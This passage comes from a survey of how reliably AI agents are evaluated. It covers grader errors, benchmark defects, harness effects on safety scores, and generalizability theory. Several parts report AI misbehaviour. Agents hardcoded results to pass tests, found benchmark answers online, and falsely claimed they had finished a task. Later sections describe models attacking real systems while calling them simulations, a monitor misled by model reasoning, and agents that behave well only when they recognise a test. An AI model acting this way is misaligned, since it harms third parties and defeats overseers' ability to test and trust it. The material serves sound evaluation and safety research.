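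| MCP-Atlas | A model that checks claims in the answer | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model that judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

The table shows that both fixed rules and model judges make many mistakes. It doesn't show which kind of grader is best, because the audit used only one model per benchmark and the tasks differ.

Vaghasiya and colleagues sort grading faults by type of grader. Graders with fixed rules may require exact wording, compare details that don't matter, accept only one way of doing the task, contain a wrong reference answer, or reward something other than finishing the task. When a model is the judge, the criteria or the verdict can change between runs, the judge may credit work that never happened, and the grading code may not follow the benchmark's published method.

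In one τ²-bench airline task, which the paper lists under retail, a user wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly gave the total as $708 ($402 + $306). The grader failed it because the answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. In another task, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the database was unchanged, which matched the expected state.

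Grading mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, 8 were good runs marked as failures and 3 were bad runs marked as successes. Correcting them would raise the score by 5 successes in 112, or about 4.5 percentage points.

Even a grader that is usually right can distort comparisons between models. In the paper's own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, the grader checks the end state with fixed rules and uses a model only for qualities such as clear communication. It agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and all 19 errors were good runs marked as failures. Six of them affected GPT-4o-mini and none affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet led by 66 tasks to 58 according to the grader, but by only 66 to 64 according to the experts.

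A grader's rate of agreement with people shows little about its reliability unless its errors are broken down by model and direction (wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected). For ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with the grader on task success in 89.5% of the cases they could judge. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search, automatic grading agreed with people on over 95% of 1,800 answers, but in 61 of the 64 disagreements the grader had accepted a wrong answer.

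Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran one LiveMCPBench setup 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs of this setup would differ by at least 7.6 points (√2 × 5.4) about a third of the time. Both the agent and the grader contributed to the variation. In every run, the grader, a language model, writes new success criteria for each task before judging the attempt, so the same attempt could pass in one run and fail in another. To measure the grader's share of the variation, a tester would have to grade the same recorded runs repeatedly.

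### Testing a grader with known answers

Designers can test a grader like any other software, by giving it cases with known answers. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, does this for tau-bench with three kinds of case:

- A run that changes nothing must fail, even if the agent recites the expected answers.
- A run that carries out the reference solution must pass.
- A run that gives a required answer in an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

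Five further checks test whether grading affects the runs being graded. For example, grading a run twice should give the same verdict and leave the same records, and the order in which runs are graded should not matter.

Chen tested these checks by planting defects in three graders. Two were tau-bench's retail and airline graders, which share their code, and the third was for an artificial domain. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective versions whose behavior differed detectably from the original's. The three they missed, one for each grader, had the same defect, which hid the grader's own errors. The checks also missed a grader that accepted a required number inside a longer one, such as 708 inside 1708. Because Chen wrote the defects, the 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the checks would find.

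The original tau-bench grader had one real defect. To work out the correct end state, it reset the database and ran the reference solution, but it never restored the agent's version. The first verdict was unaffected, because the grader recorded the agent's end state before the reset. Chen's harness, however, graded every run again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. In this second grading, an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

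Chen corrected the results by replaying the agents' recorded calls on a clean database. Over 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost 24 to 34 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Other developers had already reported the missing restoration, which doesn't distort scores from tau-bench's own software. The case shows how a grader that works in one harness can fail in another that calls it at a different time.

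Chen could not extend the test to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The test needs a correct end state to give the grader, but AppWorld creates the reference run only inside its own program, and an outside harness could not correctly rebuild the end state from the recorded calls. Three of the 21 tasks Chen examined seemed usable, but only because of errors in the rebuilt states. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Designers could avoid this problem by publishing each task with a correct end state or a function that produces one.

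### ThinkingBox and the records left behind

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, and a benchmark of 507 tasks built on it. The tasks come from five invented businesses: an online shop, a hotel booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Real support cases from private collections inspired the tasks, but all the records are artificial.

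The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing records. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives some of the facts only when the agent asks. When the run ends, a program compares the whole database with the correct end state. It ignores the order of the calls but fails the agent for any missing, wrong or extra change. In 30 tasks, a model also judges the final message, for instance to check that the agent revealed no confidential information.

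In one run, an employee with read-only access to an administration program asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it but got an error because he already had access. It should have removed the old permission and then granted the new one. Instead it told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." A grader that read only this message would have passed the run.

Failed runs often look successful. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after at least one call to a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. In 43% of the failures, the model made unwanted extra changes, which a grader could miss if it checked only the requested change.

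These figures depend on the strict comparison being right. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which also uses this benchmark, reports that an agent fails if it makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard field values. Wrong values appeared in 78% of the failures, and some of those values may be harmless variations.

The current version of the paper covers 18 models, each of which attempted every task 20 times. These are five of them:

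| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra usually passes a task on every attempt or on none, while Kimi can pass nearly every task but seldom does so consistently. Astra therefore suits work that nobody checks, and Kimi suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts.

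The paper's pass^20 figures are higher than those in the table's last column for most models because the formula gives partial credit. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The simulated user's wording also varies between attempts, and technical errors count as failures, so the table measures the reliability of the whole setup, not just the model.

The models' ranking also depends on the business. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 at the online shop (80.7% to 76.3%) but lower at the hotel company (50.0% to 68.1%).

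Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had only 31 that it never passed, so Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of those 106 at least once. The correct end state was therefore reachable in most of them. Opus may have made the same mistake every time, or it may have consistently read the policy in a different but defensible way. Li and colleagues tried to remove tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which makes the second explanation less likely. Removing those tasks also leaves out a kind of work that real support staff do.

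In 477 tasks nothing checks the agent's final message, so an agent can make the right change, misdescribe it to the user and still pass. The simulated users also make mistakes. Two language models flagged 6.3% of 19,390 user replies as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, but people confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate may be nearer 3%.

### What the logs show

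A score doesn't show why an agent failed, or whether it succeeded in the intended way. To find out, someone has to examine the logs, which record the agent's instructions, calls and results, and ideally the grader's reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected logs from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to look for particular behaviors in 1,634 of the logs, from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of the findings by hand.

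In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and on programming tasks some wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. A separate search of tau-bench logs showed that one of tau-bench's official harnesses included test tasks among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs with that harness and had to discard them.

Other agents met obstacles that had little to do with their ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into a problem such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. These problems may not have caused all of those failures, since an agent can get past one and fail for another reason. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs before blaming it for the failures.

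An obstacle that every agent meets can make them all appear to lack the same skill. A CAPTCHA, for example, can stop good and bad web agents alike. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. Conflicting instructions can have a similar effect. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the information couldn't be found, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

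Limits on time, steps or tokens can also make an agent look less capable than it is. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens per run. An agent stopped much earlier would get the same zero as one that was stuck, but a reader of its log would see that it was still making progress.

Kirgis and colleagues also used logs to check tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. They judged 25 to be faulty: nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the removed tasks must have been 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

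Some of that rise could come from how they chose the tasks. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing a hard but fair task by mistake would also have raised the average. An earlier review by Amazon gives their judgment some support, since 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged were among the 25 they judged faulty. GPT-5 found 23 of those 25 but also flagged 12 others, so a model can help narrow the search but shouldn't make the final decision.

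Better grading can change how capable current agents appear on a benchmark. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton University's public leaderboard, *HAL*, now lists the benchmark as solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness based on Claude Code and the team corrected several grading errors by hand.

Logs can also contain errors. The tau-bench grader that failed to restore the database also added the reference solution's actions to the agent's record. Chen cites a public report that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's archive end with such actions. 58 of them show a complete solution even though the agent never called a tool.

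*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated log readers flagged serious flaws more often than minor ones, but were worst at recognizing faulty tools. Failed commands are common in ordinary work, and the readers often lacked the information to tell whether the benchmark's designer had intended them. The two models used as readers often disagreed, and methods that used their disagreement often outperformed either model alone.

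## Does a safety result in one harness hold in another?

A safety benchmark measures how often a model does something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving a biased answer or agreeing with a user just to please them. Most of these benchmarks question the model directly, but customers use it inside a harness, where the score may not hold.

### The same questions in three harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with 2,617 questions on six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came in four sets. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A mix of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. The last set tests for sycophancy, the tendency to give the opinion the user seems to want.

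Each model answered directly and in three harnesses:

- In the ReAct harness, the model could reason and call tools for up to five rounds.
- In the critic harness, a second copy of the model looked for unsafe, biased or false statements in the answer, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the results.

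Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the plan for the main analysis before collecting data. The plan treated a harness as equivalent to direct use if the difference was reliably within 2 percentage points. Later changes included a sixth model, a different statistical model and new sycophancy questions to replace the original ones, which turned out to test facts about AI. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

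| How the model answered | Safe answers | Change from direct use (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directly | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

ReAct and the critic both met the test for equivalence. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1/0.073).

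Much of that loss seems to come from an unintended flaw in the map-reduce harness, which usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice. The calls that handled the parts of a split question therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had never seen. Gringras repeated 200 of the questions with the options restored in every call. Four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 regained nothing. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so restoring the options may not explain the whole recovery.

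A separate comparison used multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The share of safe answers was higher with the open-ended versions, at 99.2% compared with 94.3% on BBQ and 53.3% compared with 33.7% on sycophancy. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended questions. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the others, so some of these differences may come from the grading. Either way, a harness that changes the format can change a safety score without making the model any more or less safe.

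### Why a small average effect is not enough

The average change of 0.8 points covers six models, and a team that uses a critic harness probably uses only one, so the average alone doesn't justify relying on the direct score.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | ReAct (points) | Critic (points) | Map-reduce (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
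| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The critic changed the scores of three models by almost 4 points, twice the margin for equivalence, but not all in the same direction. (Gemini's direct score looks high partly because it leaves out the sycophancy questions.)

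The differences are larger on single benchmarks. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the share of independent answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Someone who tested only Llama 4 would recommend map-reduce as a remedy for sycophancy, even though it made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic.

Opposite effects can also cancel within one benchmark. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage provided, so the right answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%. It lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because a critic looking for bias pushes the model toward "unknown" even when the passage contains the answer. An assistant that screens job applications could become much less useful in this way while its overall safety score hardly changed.

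Gringras also calculated that the type of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The harness's share would be small even if its effect were serious. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so with an average safe rate of 0.737, the variance across answers is 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The four harness averages in the first table have a variance of 0.00086, about 0.4% of that. A loss of 7 points in one harness out of four is therefore enough to produce a share of this size. The calculation also leaves out effects that cancel between models. Much of the 15.1% reflects the difficulty of the sycophancy questions, on which models gave a safe answer only 33.8% of the time in direct use.

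Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software and also included it among the models tested, which could have favored Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about agents that act. Its ReAct harness offered a calculator, a text search within the question and a scratchpad, none of which could send a message, delete a file or spend money. The model called one of these tools in about a quarter of the runs.

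### From answers to actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against judging agents by how a model answers questions about what it would do, or which action is right, in a described situation. To conclude from these answers that the model is safe in use, you have to assume that they predict what it does inside a harness, and that its behavior in some situations predicts its behavior in others.

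They compare this with personality tests. A questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people who score high also behave in an extraverted way. They see four reasons to doubt this connection for language models: answering a questionnaire differs from working as an agent in the inputs, the possible outputs, the interaction with an environment and the processing inside the model.

One of their examples shows how the inputs differ. The questionnaire version tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that according to an email a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. The agent's version is a jumble of office material, with colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a folder of deployment instructions. Nothing in it identifies the situation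 as a moral choice. The agent would have to work out that the upgrade affects it and that it could copy itself, and its tools would let it do many things besides answer yes or no.

A questionnaire can be useful without resembling the behavior it is meant to predict. Personality questionnaires look nothing like a party, but they are still useful if the answers correlate with what people do there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether this holds for agents is still an open question. Defending questionnaires for agents on these grounds requires evidence of that correlation, which a benchmark that only collects answers can't provide.

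### Realistic tools and the recognition of tests

An alternative is to give the agent tools and watch what it does, but the model may recognize the test, as GPT-5.2 could with SWE-bench, and behave better than it would in real use.

Fake tools are one of the signs by which a model can recognize a test. In Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, a language model acting as auditor invents a situation for the model under test and plays the user and the tools. By default, the auditor also makes up the system prompt, the tool definitions and any code. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt.

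To measure realism, the study showed a judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, one audit and one record of real work, and asked it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real work, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In the audits, the model being tested had to fix a program so that it passed an impossible test, with instructions not to edit the tests. Over 50 audits, the real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real system prompts and tool definitions without the code also raised it substantially.

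The model under test, also Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Perhaps it wasn't adjusting its behavior to being tested. But the judge still identified about two-thirds of these audits, so the experiment can't show what the model would do if it couldn't recognize the test.

Real tools helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In one scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent this. With real tools and prompts, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and prompts to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests when the user asked for something harmful. OpenAI's simulation of its programming agent reached a win rate close to 50%, but it started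 from records of ordinary work.

Kissane and colleagues compared the audits with only 25 to 30 real records at a time. The Claude Code records all came from one researcher's work, so a more varied set could give different win rates.

### What a safe test has to leave out

Even with better tools, safety tests may never be fully realistic. If the designer doesn't yet trust an agent, the test must prevent it from doing serious harm whatever it tries. But a useful deployment gives the agent some real power, such as control of a company's payments, so some opportunities to do harm exist only in deployment.

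Suppose an agent has harmful goals and wants to hide them from its developer. It could behave well by default and act on those goals only when it was certain that an opportunity was real. A few clear cases would be enough, so it wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly. Such an agent could pass any number of tests, and statistical bounds based on repeated success wouldn't apply to the cases that matter. Even a 50% win rate at telling tests from real opportunities would not rule this out, since an average can hide a small group of situations that are easy to recognize.

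The same problem affects measurements of how well the agent recognizes tests. A researcher can build an imitation test and an imitation deployment and check whether the agent treats them differently. But both must be safe, so the imitation deployment is also a test. An agent that labels both as tests is correct, and the researcher still doesn't know how it would respond to a real deployment.

The best reply to this argument is that it assumes a more capable agent than a developer may have. A developer could make the imitation deployment differ from the test more obviously than a real deployment would. If the model can't tell the two apart, it probably can't tell a real deployment from the test either. The developer might then trust that model for a limited purpose, and repeat the exercise with the next model.

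This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing which task is harder. A real deployment may contain a trivial clue the developer forgot, such as a date later than any used in testing. The reply is therefore much more convincing for a weak model doing low-stakes work than for a strong one with broad access.

### Tests that reached real systems

Two sets of incidents in 2026 are unusual evidence because the agents under test could affect the real world. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

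Anthropic had first described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of that run with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often in replays with hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

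These models behaved badly during a test, whereas the argument above concerns models that hide bad behavior until after testing. In some of the cases, they wrongly described real systems as simulated. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this mistake, because models practice largely in simulated environments and may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, making tests look more like deployment solves only part of the problem, since a model may also mistake deployment for a test.

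The pre-release audits had not indicated misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. A new test can fill that gap in coverage, and Anthropic has since added one.

The model's explanations also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results. A safety grader that relies on an agent's account of its situation can fail in the same way as a grader that marks a task complete because the agent wrote "Done".

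### Telling the model that the target is real

The other incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked an unrelated software project.

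In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run with simulated tools. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the summary that the harness had put in place of the earlier history. Up to 16 edits stated or implied that the person responsible for the project was real and had no part in the exercise. The model then either continued the task or answered questions about it.

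After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A harness would usually put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might give it more weight.

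This experiment can help settle the dispute over questionnaires because the same model had the same information in both conditions. Six of the seven models often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The tools were also simulated, so a model had some reason to doubt the edited summary.

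### Two tests of similar behavior

Both organizations then built larger simulated tests based on the incidents, each using its own version of Petri. They had four models in common:

| Model | Anthropic: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI: runs that reached the last stage of an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
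| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both. But the rate for Mythos 5.1 differs by a factor of about 100 between the two, so neither number can be treated as the general rate of such behavior. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because Anthropic counted several kinds of harmful action, including some that AISI treats as earlier stages. Anthropic's auditor also tries to provoke bad behavior, which the company warns probably inflates the rates.

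Both tests suggest that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, but some of the improvement could come from their recognizing the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was fake. GPT-6 Astra, which reached the last stage in 32% of AISI's runs, stated in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated.

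Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model knows the situation is simulated. The incidents support this, since a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being evaluated. UK AISI cautioned that it could not rule this out after earlier tests in which newer models did better.

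A low rate can also depend on what the tools allow. In AISI's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a 0% rate of reaching the last stage of an attack. When Opus 5.5 stopped, its reasoning was mostly that going further would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well reach the last stage in some runs with tools that removed them.

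## How many tasks, harnesses and tool sets does a reliable comparison need?

Anthropic and UK AISI measured very different rates of misbehavior for Claude Mythos 5.1, partly because they built their tests differently. Most agent scores vary less than that, but each depends on the tester's choice of tasks, harness and tools, and another tester might reasonably have chosen differently. Exam designers have the same problem, because a student's essay grade depends on the question and the rater as well as the student. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to measure how much each of these contributes to a score.

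NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, has an example in which 100 students answer four essay questions and two raters grade every essay. The variance between students is 0.25. Another 0.15 comes from students doing better on some questions than on others, 0.04 from raters favoring particular students, and 0.12 from everything else that affects individual grades. The reliability of a student's average grade is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between students. Suppose each student gets eight grades:

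- If eight raters grade one essay, the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04/8 + 0.12/8) ≈ 0.60.
- If two raters grade four essays, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15/4 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/8) ≈ 0.78.

Both plans use the same number of grades, but the second averages over what varies most. The theory calls the question and the rater "facets", meaning testing conditions that could have been different. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, by Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, treats a student's score as a sample from all possible tasks, occasions, raters and measurement methods. An agent's score is similarly a sample from the possible tasks, harnesses and tool surfaces.

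### What counts as error depends on the claim

The same variation can be useful information for one claim and error for another:

- "Model X is better than model Y" should hold in harnesses generally, so an advantage that X has only in one harness is error.
- "X in Claude Code is better than Y in Codex" is about two complete systems. How well each model suits its harness is part of what the tester wants to measure.
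- "X solves 70% of tasks like these" is about the score itself. An easy set of tasks or a generous harness makes it wrong, even if every model benefits equally.

If all the models use the same harness and it adds five points to every score, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when a harness raises some models' scores more than others. As an illustration, in the small tau-bench test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness and finished behind it in another. That gap was one task out of 15, which is too small to establish that the harnesses affected the two models differently.

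### The formula for ranking models

If every model attempts the same nᵢ tasks in the same nₐ harnesses, then

reliability = M / (M + IM/nᵢ + MA/nₐ + e/(nᵢnₐ))

M is the variance between models. IM measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and MA measures how much it changes from harness to harness. The remainder, e, combines random variation between reruns with effects specific to one model on one task in one harness.

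This example uses the invented values M = 1, IM = 1 and MA = 0.8. It sets e to 3.29 (π²/3), a standard value for pass/fail results measured in log-odds, where a success probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Test | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 tasks in one harness | 50 | 0.53 |
| 500 tasks in one harness | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10 tasks in each of five harnesses | 50 | 0.75 |

Using ten times as many tasks hardly helps, while spreading the original 50 runs over five harnesses helps a lot. As the number of tasks grows, IM/nᵢ and e/(nᵢnₐ) shrink toward zero, but MA/nₐ stays the same. With endless tasks in one harness, the reliability can therefore only approach

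M / (M + MA) = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56

Reruns have a similar limit. Even if e were entirely rerun noise, repeating the 50 tasks endlessly in one harness would raise the reliability to only 1/1.82, or 0.55.

Reliability is also the squared correlation between the models' test scores and the scores they would average over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the test ranks two randomly chosen models correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π, which is 76% for a reliability of 0.53 and 83% for 0.75.

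The five-harness test could be even more reliable if the models attempted a different set of ten tasks in each harness, or 50 tasks in all. The reliability would then be about 0.80. But the tester couldn't fairly compare the harnesses, because the tasks would differ between them.

These figures also depend on which models are compared. If the models were half as far apart, M would fall from 1 to 0.25. With the other values unchanged, the reliability of ten tasks in five harnesses would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may therefore be unable to rank the leading models.

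### Estimates from public benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this theory to 22 benchmarks. Their main results come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They use the other 13 benchmarks, from Harbor-Index, mainly to check one of their conclusions.

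Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Reliability is higher for the combinations because MA counts as a real difference between them. In the invented example, running 50 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of 0.53 for ranking the models and 1.8/(1.8 + 4.29/50), or 0.95, for ranking the combinations of those models with that harness.

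The figures for models are for testing in one harness. Their ceiling, the reliability with endless tasks, equals M/(M + MA), so a tester can use it to find MA/M and then estimate how many harnesses would be enough. With nₐ harnesses and plenty of tasks, reliability is M/(M + MA/nₐ), which reaches 0.75 when nₐ is three times MA/M. Hardy and colleagues don't report the last column below, but it follows from their ceilings.

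| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability of model ranking | Ceiling with endless tasks | Harnesses needed for 0.75, with endless tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2 |
| tau-bench airline | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 3 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 5 |
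| GAIA | 165 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 7 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 12 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 17 |

SciCode and ScienceAgentBench test scientific programming, and USACO uses programming contest problems. CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable ranking with only 45 tasks, while Online Mind2Web has the least reliable with 300. Adding unlimited tasks would raise any benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10, the gain for tau-bench's airline tasks.

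Hardy and colleagues also measured how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. This range is almost the same as the one for the reliability of model rankings, because the two formulas are nearly identical when there is one harness and many tasks. The agreement figures therefore don't independently confirm the low reliabilities.

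### How uncertain the estimates are

Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, which is very few for estimating how much harnesses vary. On Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement between harnesses runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The number of harnesses needed, estimated at 17, could therefore be as low as 3 or as high as several hundred. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard is 0.631 to 0.947, so agreement is very probably better on that benchmark than on Online Mind2Web.

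Many models also ran in only one harness. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 24 models and two harnesses made only 26 combinations, so just two models ran in both. On USACO, only one of 13 did. The estimates for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical method. For USACO, one common method estimates the variance between models at zero, while the method Hardy and colleagues prefer estimates it at about 5% of the total. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, reviewed the problem of unstable variance estimates in educational testing.

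The number of harnesses needed may also depend on how much they differ. Most of the nine benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark, and harnesses this different may suit different models. Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that the harness had more effect than the model on which tasks an agent solved. But Liu and Han compared three well-developed programming harnesses and found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. A tester choosing among similar harnesses may therefore need fewer of them than the table suggests.

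The log-odds scale also makes the figures harder to apply to percentage scores. A rise of 1 in log-odds raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. Hardy and colleagues therefore call their results approximate for rankings by percentage of tasks solved.

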